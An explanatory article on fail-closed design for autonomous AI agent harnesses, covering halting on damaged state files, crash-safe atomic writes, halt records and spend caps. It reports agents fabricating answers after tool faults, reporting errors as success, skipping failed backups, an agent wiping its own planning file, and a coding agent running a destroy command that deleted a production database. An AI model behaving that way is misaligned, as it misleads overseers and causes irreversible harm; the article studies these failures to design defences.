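# Fail-Closed Design in Autonomous Agent Software: Halting on Damaged State, Crash-Safe Writes, Locks and Spend Caps

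## What it means for an agent to fail closed

Fail-closed design means building a system so that it does not act when one of its checks fails or cannot be run. Engineers have long applied it to locks, valves and computer access controls. It now matters for autonomous AI agents, which run for hours or days without supervision, keep their own records on disk and spend money every time they call a language model. An agent system that fails closed stops when its records are damaged, when another copy of it is already running or when it has spent its budget. Ordinary software around the model implements these stops, and most of the ideas behind it are decades older than language models.

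### The loop, the harness and the bill

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Agent SDK overview*, defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are small functions that do things like read a file or run a command. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes the cycle that connects the model to its tools. The model emits a tool call, and a program on the user's side runs it and appends the result to the conversation. The next request contains the whole conversation so far, which the model uses to pick its next action. The harness is the ordinary code that does everything in this cycle except choose the actions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" in this sense, for the core loop and execution logic of the company's coding agent, Codex.

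The agent's loop ends when the model replies with text alone. In an example from Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the model fixes a bug in a login module in four turns. It edits the file and re-runs the tests in the third turn, then makes no tool call in the fourth and reports that the tests pass. A developer can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent. Without these caps, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

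Model providers bill by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Each new request includes the earlier messages and tool calls, so the prompt grows along with the conversation, as OpenAI explains, and the bill grows faster than the work. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 turns the conversation holds 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million, because it sent the text of the first turn fifty times over. (Providers often discount repeated text, which flattens the curve without straightening it.)

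The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to save the agent's state to disk and read it back. State is whatever the agent will need later, such as its task list, its settings or the day's spending so far. If the state the harness reads back is wrong, the model has no memory to check it against.

### Failing closed, and some terms that sound like it

A door with an electric lock fails closed if it stays locked during a power cut, and fails open if it unlocks. The same terms apply to any software check that stands between a program and an action. A harness fails closed if it refuses further action when the check fails or cannot run, and fails open if it carries on.

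Programmers tend to forget the "cannot run" half of that definition. Refusing a call because the budget is spent takes one line of code. It is less obvious what to do when the budget check crashes, times out or finds no spending file, and someone has to decide that in advance. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, requires rejection when fields are missing, state is stale or the policy checker hits an error. The robot's controller must not execute the model's raw command merely because the authorization component has crashed. A separate, narrow policy covers a few emergency actions, such as stopping motion or requesting human help.

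Fail-safe differs from fail-closed, though people often use the terms interchangeably. When a fail-safe system breaks, it ends up in the condition that does the least harm. In a burning building that means unlocked doors, so a fail-safe door has to fail open. For an agent, the least harmful condition is usually a halt, a stop that lasts until a stated condition is met or a person clears it, but stopping can also do damage.

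A fail-fast component reports an error as soon as it meets one and leaves the response to the code that called it. For example, a function that reads the agent's tasks file is fail-fast if it raises an error at the first malformed line. Whether the system fails closed depends on the code that catches the error. If that code logs the error and substitutes an empty task list, the system fails open even though the function failed fast.

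Fail-stop is stricter. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, defined a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before its effects become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* also requires that other fail-stop processors can detect the halt and can still read a fixed portion of the halted processor's storage. Engineers can only approximate such a machine. A language model does not come close, because no error handler detects its wrong answers as internal failures. The harness can come closer, at least for the conditions that code can test.

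### Where the principle comes from

The classic statement of this idea is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information. One is fail-safe defaults ("fail-closed" in the vocabulary above), which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the mechanism denies access by default and identifies the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a programmer's mistake in such a mechanism tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon notices. If the mechanism instead lists exclusions, a mistake tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

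The argument also applies to agents, but a halt needs to come with an alarm. On a shared computer in 1975, a wrongful refusal usually affected a person at a terminal, who could complain. An agent that halts overnight has no such user, and from outside it looks much like an agent with no work to do. Without an alarm, a wrongful refusal can go unnoticed just as wrongly granted access can, which removes a good part of the case for failing closed.

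The related principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are skeptical of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Both points apply to agents, because a scheduled agent starts up many times a day, sometimes after a crash, and a check that ran once last week offers little assurance.

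NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalog published by the US standards agency, contains two controls that bear directly on agents. Under SC-24, "Fail in Known State", an organization names the failures that concern it, the state the system should fail into, and the information that must survive. Preserving that information makes it easier to restart with less disruption. SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures", calls for a list of failure conditions with a procedure for each. The suggested procedures include alerting the operators and giving them specific instructions, such as to do nothing, restore settings, shut down processes, restart the system or contact a designated person.

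Both controls are useful templates, but they consist largely of blanks for the organization to fill in. NIST does not require the known state to be a halted one, so the engineer still has to decide that the system should stop. A system that restarted itself indefinitely after every failure would arguably satisfy SI-17 if the organization had specified that procedure.

### Why agents need the rule in writing

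Conventional programs have some of this protection by default. A script that tries to open a missing file usually crashes if it has no instructions for that case, and a crashed script spends nothing. To prevent the crash, programmers have to write code that catches the error and carries on. An agent carries on by default. Woo and colleagues point out that when a tool fails, the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation, and the model picks another action. An error doesn't end the loop unless somebody has added a rule to the harness.

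In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They injected one of nine kinds of fault into a chosen tool call and graded the final answers against the known truth. Over 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs the agents reported the problem or gave no result, and in 17.3% they asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. That last figure ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may well assert such answers less often.

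The kind of fault explained more of the fabrication than the choice of model did. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, the agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. When a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, they fabricated in 38.3%. One agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. In a further test, the faulty call stayed the same and only what it returned varied. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when it returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. Telling the agents never to invent a value lowered fabrication overall but not for truncated data (38% without the instruction, 40% with it), because an agent that has not noticed a gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

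A half-written tasks file resembles a truncated query result. This comparison is an extrapolation, because the experiment broke the agents' tools but not their saved state. If it holds, a harness that gives the model whatever it finds on disk recreates the worst case in the study. Replacing the damaged data with a plain error message would help, but the model might still invent something in about one run in six. Halting before the model receives the file would prevent that.

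*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when a protective step such as a backup or a scan failed, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an eight-week postmortem of a production system, which introduced the term "fail-plausible" for failures in which the model reports an error as success. This is worse for the operator than an ordinary fail-open failure because the agent's own report looks fine.

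The claim that models always press on would be too strong. After a temporary error, where repeating the call was the right move, five of six mid-sized open models that Woo and colleagues tested repeated it in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. The same feedback also led to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. This variation seems a better reason for distrust than any fixed tendency to continue, because the reaction depends on details that the person writing the harness may not have thought about.

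The ability to improvise is much of what people want from an agent. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a blocked file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on such faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Failing closed is for the few conditions under which the run should end regardless of what the model would have done, and the harness has to test for those conditions in code.

### An hourly agent with $20 a day

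Consider an agent that wakes every hour, reads its tasks from one file, works through what it can, and records its spending in a second file, the ledger. It may spend $20 a day, which comes to about 83 cents per run if the work spreads evenly. Nobody is watching. Before the model takes any action, the harness needs an answer to four questions:

1. Is the state sound? Both files have to be present and readable, with contents that make sense.
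2. Will the next write survive a crash? If the agent sends an invoice and the record of it disappears, the next run may send the invoice again.
3. Is another copy running? The nine o'clock run may still be busy at ten, and two runs working from the same files can do the same task twice or overwrite each other's records.
4. Is there money left? The harness has to know this before it sends the next call, since the provider will bill for the call either way.

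A system that fails closed treats "unknown" as the unfavorable answer to every question it checks before acting. Suppose a crash has left the ledger empty. A harness that reads an empty file as zero dollars spent will give the agent a fresh $20, and if this happened at each of 24 daily wake-ups, the real ceiling would be $480 a day. The budget check works as written but starts from a wrong figure, so the harness has to confirm that its state is sound before it checks the budget.

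*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that enforcement helps only to the extent that the recorded state is correct, and that a gate relying on incorrect state refuses correct actions. For example, if a healthy agent has a daily cap of $20, a ledger that wrongly shows $20 spent will stop it until midnight.

A research harness in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) follows much the same order. It verifies its saved memory and counters at startup, and if it detects tampering, it returns to the last checkpoint that passed verification, or halts if there is none. It verifies them again at the start of every iteration. Its budgets limit risky actions rather than dollars, and it also checks them during each iteration so that an agent cannot use several times its allowance before the next scheduled check.

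## Stopping when saved state is missing or damaged

Agent systems often lose saved state during ordinary restarts and updates. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers, which are disposable packages of a program and its files. Of the 265 systems that needed to keep state between requests, 99 (37.4%) lost it when the process restarted, and 110 (41.5%) lost it when the container was replaced, as happens in any routine update. The researchers then ran 12 of the systems and deliberately triggered such events. Of the 16 failures they had predicted from the code, 14 occurred. The files were missing because the platform had deleted them, as its documentation says it will, and not because they had been corrupted.

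Startup code therefore meets absent files in ordinary operation, as well as the occasional mangled one.

### Missing, empty and unreadable

If the ledger is missing, either the agent has never run and has spent nothing, or something removed the file and nobody knows what the agent has spent. The operating system returns the same "no such file" error in both cases.

An empty ledger differs from a missing one because something must have created it. Its contents were either never written or lost later, which can happen when a crash interrupts a write. According to Eclipse Che's *Troubleshoot Claude Code configuration persistence*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reports its settings file as corrupted if someone created it empty, and offers to reset it to defaults. A file containing only `{}` causes no error, because it is valid even though it has no settings.

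The operating system may also refuse to open a file that exists. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. In the longest incident, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the diagnosis pipeline recorded as normal. A harness makes the same mistake if it starts a new spending ledger whenever it can't open the old one, because it then counts earlier spending as zero.

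In another of Wu's incidents, a component looked for a registry file in three wrong places and fell back to running without its filter for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line, and the unit tests passed because they put the file where the code expected it.

Treating a damaged file as a missing one can also destroy data that was still recoverable. In a coding transcript on Traces, a settings loader returned empty settings when the file contained invalid JSON (a common text format for structured data). The next save wrote back only the fields that had changed, erasing the rest. The proposed fix lets the program create a missing file but never write to one that failed to parse.

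It seems safer for the harness never to create a ledger at startup. Instead, a person runs a setup command once, which writes a ledger showing zero dollars, and ordinary runs halt if they don't find one. This adds one manual step per installation. The harness could avoid that step by leaving a marker on disk during its first run and treating a missing ledger as damage whenever the marker exists. In a container, however, the marker and the ledger would vanish together, and every update would look like a first run.

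### From parsing to plausibility

Parsing, which turns the file's text into data, catches most truncation in a format like JSON, where every opening brace needs a closing one. It also catches files full of garbage. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Bug: Cannot access Chatgpt after new update* describes a Codex settings file that had been overwritten with null bytes, which stopped the app from starting. Formats made of independent lines give less protection. If a ledger with one line per model call loses its last forty lines, it still parses, but its total is less than the agent has spent.

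A schema lists the fields that a file must have, with their types and permitted ranges. Checking a ledger against its schema catches a missing spending field, or text where the amount should be. A strict schema also rejects fields that it doesn't list. Otherwise, if somebody types `dialy_cap` into the settings, a lenient reader will ignore the misspelled field and the agent will run with the default cap, or none. Range checks also matter because Python's standard JSON reader accepts the value NaN ("not a number"). NaN never counts as being at least 20, so a rule that halts the agent at $20 would never fire.

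A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents and stored for later comparison. If a disk error, a partial overwrite or a hand edit changes the contents, a newly computed checksum will no longer match the stored one. But the check won't detect wrong contents that the harness wrote properly, because the harness computes a new checksum for whatever it writes. It also won't detect an old ledger that someone has copied back along with its checksum. Checksums may also cover only some files. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, OpenClaw uses checksums to verify the database snapshots in its backups, but its verification of a whole backup archive doesn't check ordinary files against checksums of their contents.

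The harness should also check which version of the program wrote the file. Suppose an old harness records spending in dollars and a new one records it in cents. After the update, the new harness reads "19.5" as less than 20 cents and allows the agent almost another full day's budget. The value has the right type, falls within the permitted range and matches its checksum. A version number in the file prevents this error if the harness either converts old files or halts on versions it doesn't know. OpenClaw's *Versioning contract* calls matching version numbers "necessary but not sufficient", since a release can add a table or a column without raising the number. OpenClaw therefore also compares a database's actual structure with the one it needs.

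The last check compares the values with each other and with earlier ones. The total should equal the sum of the entries, and the date shouldn't be in the future. The day's total also shouldn't fall, but to check that, the harness needs to record the highest figure so far in a separate file, because losing the ledger would also lose its history. This rule needs two limits to avoid false alarms, which lead people to switch checks off. It should compare only figures from the same date, because spending resets to zero at midnight. It should also count only confirmed costs, because a total that includes estimates for calls in progress falls whenever a call costs less than estimated.

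None of these checks catches a wrong value that looks reasonable, such as $12 in place of $14. The harness can only catch such an error by comparing the saved value with an outside record, such as the provider's usage figures.

### Two valid files with the wrong contents

On April 19, 2026, an autonomous agent called Bob found that it had wiped most of its own planning file, an incident it describes in *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026). The file had held 248 lines, including more than 20 scored ideas for future work and the criteria for scoring them. In an earlier session, Bob had meant to add one evaluation result but instead replaced the whole file with a single bullet point. The new file was valid Markdown and passed every automated check at commit time, and the session was logged as productive.

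Nobody noticed for hours. Then a script that compares news items with the agent's tracked ideas reported 20 new items and none already tracked, which was absurd because the workspace had been tracking ideas for months. Restoring the file took about ten minutes because it was in Git, a version-control system that keeps every committed version.

A parser or a checksum would have accepted this file, since the agent had written exactly what it meant to write. Bob's post proposes two checks that would have stopped it at the commit. One flags any commit that removes more than half of a known file, and the other confirms that the expected headings and table rows are still there. If the size check compares each version only with the one before, a file that loses 40% of its contents in each of three sessions never triggers it, even though the file shrinks to about a fifth of its original size. Comparing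 against the last approved copy would fix this.

The second case was much more expensive. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the teaching community DataTalks.Club, manages its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it has built, and if something is missing from the list, it proposes to build it again. freeCodeCamp illustrates this with a lost record of a subnet.

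In February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a small website to this setup. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that he had just changed laptops and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform produced a plan to build everything from scratch. In a later interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan would have created about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it had begun to carry out the plan before he could stop it.

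The agent then began deleting the duplicates, and Grigorev fetched an archive containing the production state file from his old laptop. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the production one. When the agent suggested `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, he still thought the file listed only duplicates and let it go ahead. The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, along with the network, the load balancers and the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

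Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. The loss did begin there, but the missing state file alone had produced only some unwanted duplicates. The deletion required a complete and valid state file in the wrong place, which format checks would have passed. A comparison over time might have caught it, because the list had grown from a handful of duplicates to an entire production system between two commands. Halting on the missing file would have been earlier and simpler, because a project with live servers and no state file is never in a normal condition.

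Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent, which had advised him at the start to keep the two projects separate. He has since moved the state file to shared storage and now runs Terraform commands himself.

### Four responses to a failed check

The agent in the earlier example can spend $20 a day. At 3 p.m., the harness can't parse the agent's ledger. The agent has spent $14, but the last-known-good copy (the most recent version that passed validation) is an hour old and shows $13. The harness can halt, restore the copy, continue in read-only mode or reset the ledger to its defaults.

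| Response | Spending on record afterwards | Most the agent can spend that day |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Unknown | $14 |
| Restore the last-known-good copy | $13 | $21 |
| Continue read-only, with no model calls | Unknown | $14 |
| Reset to defaults | $0 | $34 |

The agent can exceed its cap by whatever spending is missing from the ledger. If the cap is $20 a day, the harness resets the ledger at every crash, and each crash comes just before the agent reaches the cap, then *k* crashes allow it to spend $20 × (*k* + 1). If the harness instead restores a copy made after every run, each crash loses at most one run's spending. With ten crashes in a day, resets allow up to $220, while restores allow about $28 if each loses 83 cents, the cost of an average run.

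If no run may spend more than $3, the harness can be stricter still by restoring the $13 copy and adding $3 for the run it can't account for. The agent loses at most $3 of its allowance that day, and it can't exceed the cap.

The same approach doesn't work for the tasks file, because restoring an old copy doesn't undo emails or payments sent since it was made. If the agent sent an invoice in that time, the restored file still lists it as unsent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of checkpoint and rollback in five agent frameworks. The analysis identified five ways the process can go wrong and demonstrated a double payment and a bypassed malware check.

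The copy also has to exist and work. The command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its snapshots. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a script restores the latest one into a fresh database and runs a query on it. An agent's memory may have no suitable copy at all because, according to *Always-On Agents*, the storage layer that can roll back is usually separate from the one that holds the memory.

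A language-model agent spends money even when it only reads, so read-only operation with a damaged ledger has to be limited to status pages, logs and repair commands, with no calls to the model. If only the tasks file is damaged, the model could still answer questions, but it would be working from partial data, the condition under which Kaynar and colleagues saw the most fabrication.

Resetting is fine for a cache or anything else the system can rebuild. Otherwise, whether resetting is safe depends on whether the default permits or forbids action. An empty list of permitted tools leaves the agent unable to do much harm. The filter in Wu's incident had a permissive default, as does a ledger that starts at zero. The restrictive default for an unreadable ledger is "$20 spent", which in effect halts the agent until midnight.

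So the right response depends on the file, and I doubt one global setting would work for all of them. The hourly agent could reasonably restore the ledger with the extra charge, halt on a damaged tasks file and rebuild any caches.

### How OpenClaw treats its settings file

OpenClaw's documentation describes these choices in unusual detail. OpenClaw runs as one long-running server process, and its settings file controls who may message the agent, which models it uses and which tasks it runs on a schedule.

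According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, OpenClaw starts with safe defaults if its configuration file is missing. If the file exists but contains an unknown field, a wrong type or an invalid value, the server does not start, and only diagnostic and repair commands work. OpenClaw also blocks the start if an existing file lacks the setting for the server's mode, since something has probably overwritten the file.

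OpenClaw became slightly less strict over the year. In May 2026, its *Troubleshooting* stated that startup "fails closed instead of rewriting" the file. By November, the server automatically replaced outdated field names at startup, but only if the entire result then validated, and it kept the previous version. This seems a fair trade because the conversions are fixed in advance and don't require guessing what the user wanted.

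A running server has more options than one that is starting up, because it already holds a valid configuration in memory. OpenClaw's *Config hot reload* explains that the server watches the file, waits for the editor to finish saving, and validates the edit before applying it. If the edit is invalid, the server skips it and keeps its current settings. This avoids an outage over a typo, but the bad file stays on disk. Unless somebody repairs it, the server will refuse to start at its next restart, perhaps weeks later, when nobody remembers the edit. The log line about the skipped reload should therefore trigger an alert.

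OpenClaw also checks its own writes before they reach the file. It blocks a write that would drop the server's mode setting or shrink the file by more than half, unless the caller has explicitly allowed a destructive change. When it blocks a write, it tries to save the rejected text in a separate file for inspection. Bob's one-line replacement would have failed the size test by a wide margin.

After each successful start, the server keeps a last-known-good copy of its config file, but it never restores that copy by itself. A person has to run the repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, or accept an offer to run it during an interactive start. The command saves the broken file before replacing it. If that save fails, it changes nothing and issues a warning, as OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks* describes.

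Bad contents could still spread if they were saved as the new last-known-good copy. OpenClaw doesn't promote a file that has placeholders such as `***` where passwords should be, or one that has shrunk suspiciously. It also doesn't treat a later, harmless edit to a truncated file as approval of the earlier loss, so the intact copy remains available. This protects against gradual shrinkage, which a simple size check can miss.

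The guard against older versions is for machines with two copies of OpenClaw installed, which can happen after an update. Each time OpenClaw writes the settings file, it stamps the file with its version. An older copy can still read the file, but it refuses to start, stop or reinstall the service. OpenClaw's *Updates and rollbacks* warns users not to delete the stamp to get past the guard. To return to the older version, users should restore the backup from before the update and the matching release.

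### Making the halt outlast a restart

If an agent halts only by stopping its process, the halt lasts until something starts the process again. The scheduler will restart the hourly agent within the hour. If the ledger is still damaged, the next run will fail the same check and stop, so a separate record of the halt may seem unnecessary.

Moving a damaged file aside can remove the evidence that later runs need in order to stop. Suppose the nine o'clock run finds a damaged ledger, moves it aside for later inspection and stops. At ten the harness finds no ledger. If it treats this as a first run, the agent gets another $20 to spend. Moving the file and starting a new ledger are each reasonable, but together they clear the halt without human involvement. The user in the *Bug* thread did the same thing deliberately, renaming the damaged Codex settings file so that the app would generate a clean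 one. This worked, but the app's list of local projects had also been reset, and existing tasks temporarily appeared in the wrong place.

The harness should therefore write a halt record to disk before it exits or moves anything. The record should give the time, the failed check and the location of the damaged file. The harness should look for this record first on every start and stop the run if it exists, even if its contents are garbled.

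The opposite failure is losing the halt record, which lets the agent run. Among 56 systems that pause to wait for a person, Mastouri and colleagues found that 23 lost the paused run at a restart. A halt record kept only in memory or inside a disposable container would be lost in the same way. The setup rule for the ledger still keeps the agent from running in a new container, because the ledger is missing too.

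A full disk may prevent the harness from writing the record, but the harness can still use its exit code to signal the supervisor, the program that restarts failed services. When OpenClaw finds a database from a newer version, it exits with status code 78, which tells its Linux service not to restart it. On macOS, it also disables its own automatic restarts. An exit code won't keep the hourly agent stopped, however, if its scheduler starts a new process every hour regardless of how the last one ended.

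Relying on the supervisor to give up is weaker still. According to OpenClaw's documentation, macOS may stop restarting a service after a burst of crashes, but someone logging in or opening the dashboard can start it again. Bernstein, a tool that supervises other agents, has an explicit stop. According to its *Agent crash loops and the parked state*, it allows three restarts within 60 seconds. At the next failure it "parks" the session, publishes an event with the last error and refuses to start the session until an operator resumes it. The reasoning is that a persistent crash loop almost always has a cause that another restart won't fix, such as a missing program or an expired token.

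The agent must not be able to change or delete the halt record. In one of Wu's incidents, an agent finished a job and saved its notes in a file it named HEARTBEAT.md, intending it as scratch space, but OpenClaw reserved that file for control instructions. For 13 hours the model answered every message with only an acknowledgment code, which the software removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. Wu's system now intercepts any attempt by the agent's file tools to write to a reserved file. A halt record needs the same protection against deletion, since an agent tidying its workspace could easily mistake it for an unneeded file.

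## Saving state so that a crash cannot damage it

A harness can damage its own records by the way it saves them. Preventing this takes a few extra lines of code, which programmers often leave out because the shorter version works until something crashes.

### What happens when a program overwrites a file

The simplest way to save a ledger in Python, opening the file for writing and dumping the data into it, can lose the data. Opening the file this way empties it before the program writes anything. Python then collects the output in memory and passes it to the operating system in blocks of several kilobytes. If the process dies before the save finishes, a small ledger will usually be empty, and a long tasks file will be cut off partway. A full disk can do the same damage without a crash, because emptying a file needs no space but refilling it does. Even when nothing fails, a dashboard that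 reads the file during a save can get incomplete data.

The right precautions depend on what crashes. If only the harness dies, for example because the operating system killed it when memory ran low, the operating system keeps running and still holds the data the harness wrote. If the whole machine loses power, that data may be lost. *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) explains that a write only moves data into the operating system's memory, and the system copies it to disk later, in batches. To force the copy, a program calls `fsync`, which waits until the disk reports that it has the data.

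### Replacing the file instead

An atomic write never touches the old version. The harness builds the new version in a separate file and then swaps it in:

```
save(path, data):
    tmp = create a new, uniquely named file in the same directory as path
    write data to tmp
    fsync(tmp)                  # the contents are now on disk
    rename(tmp, path)           # the new version replaces the old one
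    fsync(directory of path)    # the replacement is now on disk
```

The swap works because Linux man-pages' *rename(2)* guarantees that the system replaces an existing target atomically, so no other process will ever find it missing. The following table shows what a power cut leaves behind at each stage.

| Power fails | The state file holds | Also on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first `fsync` finishes | The whole old version | Perhaps an empty or partial temporary file |
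| Between the first `fsync` and the rename | The whole old version | Usually a complete temporary file |
| Between the rename and the end of the second `fsync` | The whole old version or the whole new one | Perhaps the temporary file |
| After the second `fsync` | The whole new version | Nothing |

A save is finished only when the last step completes, and the harness should wait until then before doing anything that depends on the save. If it follows this rule, it can delete leftover temporary files at startup, once it knows that no other run is using them. This includes files that look complete, because the harness had not yet acted on them.

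The harness can also run its checks on structure and plausibility on the temporary file before the rename, so that a version that fails them never replaces a good one. Ts'o's *ext4* (2022), a mailing-list message from the maintainer of a widely used Linux file system, recommends the same order of write, `fsync` and rename. It also describes how to keep a backup with almost no extra time or space, by giving the old file a second name, such as `data.conf.bak`, just before the rename.

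### What goes wrong without each step

Programmers most often skip the first `fsync` because the rename seems to be the step that matters. Without that `fsync`, the new name can reach the disk before the file's contents do. The message from Ts'o answered a report of this failure, in which a power cut after a rename could leave a settings file full of zeros and the original gone. The rename alone is enough to protect the ledger if only the process crashes, but if the power fails, it can replace a good ledger with an empty one.

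The ext4 file system has a workaround for programs that make this mistake, but it only shortens the period of danger. According to Ts'o, a program that skipped `fsync` was originally exposed for 30 seconds after a save. The workaround cut that to a few hundred milliseconds, and a later change to the defaults raised it to between 0 and 5 seconds, or 2.5 on average. If the hourly agent saves its ledger 2,400 times a day, or every 36 seconds, a power cut at a random moment would fall inside a 2.5-second window about 7% of the time. Ts'o stresses that the workaround was never a guarantee.

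Leaving out the second `fsync` does less harm. Linux man-pages' *fsync(2)* warns that flushing a file doesn't necessarily flush its directory entry, which the rename changes. After a power cut, the old version may reappear, intact but out of date. A stale ledger is still a problem because it omits money already spent, and format checks won't catch the omission. A new file may be missing altogether, and if it was a halt record, the agent can start again.

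The temporary file has to be in the same directory as the file it replaces because a rename can't move a file between mounted file systems. The system's temporary folder is often on a different file system, and the rename then fails with an error. Some functions, including Python's `shutil.move`, copy the file instead, so a crash can again leave a half-written file.

### Links, mounts, networks and Windows

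Renaming a file onto a symbolic link, a small file that points to another, replaces the link and leaves the file it pointed to unchanged. If the ledger in a container is a link to a file on permanent storage, the first atomic write replaces the link with an ordinary file and raises no error. That save and every later one stay inside the container, and the next container update deletes them. The harness should find the link's target and replace that instead. Operators who use containers should also mount the whole directory that holds the state, because renaming onto a single mounted file fails.

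On a network file system, a rename can report failure even though it succeeded. For example, the man page says this can happen if the server carries out the rename but crashes before confirming it. An error therefore leaves the outcome uncertain, so the harness should read the file again before deciding what to do.

On Windows, Python's `os.rename` fails if the destination file already exists. `os.replace` overwrites it, but can fail if another program, such as a virus scanner, has the file open. A few retries over a second or two usually get past this. If they don't, the harness should halt and never overwrite the file in place. Windows also has no simple equivalent of flushing a directory, so the newest save is less certain to survive a power cut. On macOS, `fsync` sends the data to the drive but doesn't flush the drive's own cache, which requires a separate call, `F_FULLFSYNC`.

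### Logs for history

Replacing a whole file is wasteful when the harness only needs to add one line to a long history. With an append-only log, the harness instead writes each new record at the end, calls `fsync` and never changes earlier records.

Appending isn't atomic, though. A crash can leave half a record at the end, or a file that has grown to its new length but contains garbage where the record should be. Each record therefore needs its own checksum. At startup, the harness checks every record from the beginning. If only the last one fails, a crash probably interrupted the final append, and the harness can remove that record and continue. It has to do this before appending anything, or the next record will run into the fragment and fail as well. If a bad record has good ones after it, an interrupted append can't be the cause, and the harness should halt.

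Even in the first case, the broken record in a spending log may describe a call that the provider has billed, so the harness should charge an upper estimate for it. Checksums also can't detect the loss of whole records from the end of the log, since the remaining ones are all valid. The separately stored highest total from the previous section would catch that.

Many agent tools keep conversations in this form. Claude Code logs each session in JSONL, a format with one JSON record per line, according to MongoDB's *State & Persistence* (2026). Mux, which its *AGENTS.md* describes as a desktop app for running agents in parallel, uses both kinds of storage. It keeps its configuration in a single `config.json` and each workspace's conversation in a `chat.jsonl`.

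A conversation log is vulnerable when a tool rewrites it, for example to edit or remove an earlier message. If the tool overwrites the log in place and crashes halfway, every message it had not yet rewritten is lost. The remaining lines are valid JSON, so the tool may load them without an error, and the model then continues from the shortened conversation with no sign that messages are missing. A tool can prevent this by appending new messages and using the temporary-file procedure to change old ones.

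### Databases for records that must agree

An atomic transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. SQLite is a small database that runs inside the program and keeps everything in one main file. Its transactions appear atomic even if the operating system crashes or the power fails partway through.

In its default mode, SQLite protects the database from a crash by saving the old data first. It copies the parts of the database it is about to change into a second file, the rollback journal, and flushes that file to disk. It then updates the journal's header with the number of saved pages, as *How SQLite helps you do ACID* describes, and flushes the journal again. SQLite changes the database only after this second flush. It then flushes those changes and deletes the journal, which completes the transaction. If SQLite finds a valid journal after a crash, it copies the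 old data back into the database.

SQLite's default settings protect the database from corruption but, as avi.im points out, don't ensure that the latest transaction survives a power cut. SQLite deletes the journal without flushing the directory, so the journal can reappear after a power cut and cause SQLite to reverse a transaction it had already reported as complete. In a spending ledger, that would erase the record of a payment. Setting `synchronous` to `EXTRA` adds the missing flush. SQLite's other main mode, the write-ahead log, doesn't depend on deleting a journal, because it appends new data to a log first and copies it into the database later.

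The hourly agent could reasonably use all three methods. Atomic replacement suits its settings, because they are short and people edit them by hand, and a log suits its history of actions. The ledger and the task list belong in SQLite if a finished task and its cost must be saved together, although nobody can then inspect or repair them in a text editor. According to the MongoDB post, the main drawback of putting everything in one transaction is usually delay, but a few milliseconds matter little when the agent already waits seconds for each model reply.

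### Mature software gets this wrong too

Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, tested established programs to see how well they survive crashes. They first examined six Linux file systems in 16 configurations. Their tool recorded the blocks that a small workload sent to disk, rearranged them in orders that a crash could produce, and checked what was left. The crash guarantees varied widely, even between configurations of the same file system.

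A second tool, ALICE, tested 11 applications, including SQLite, PostgreSQL and Git. It recorded each program's file operations, constructed the states that a crash could leave behind, and ran a script on each state to check whether the data was intact. It found 60 places in the code that relied on behavior the file system might not provide. Of these, 25 could leave the application unable to open its data, 17 could make reads or writes fail, 12 could lose data and 5 could cause silent errors.

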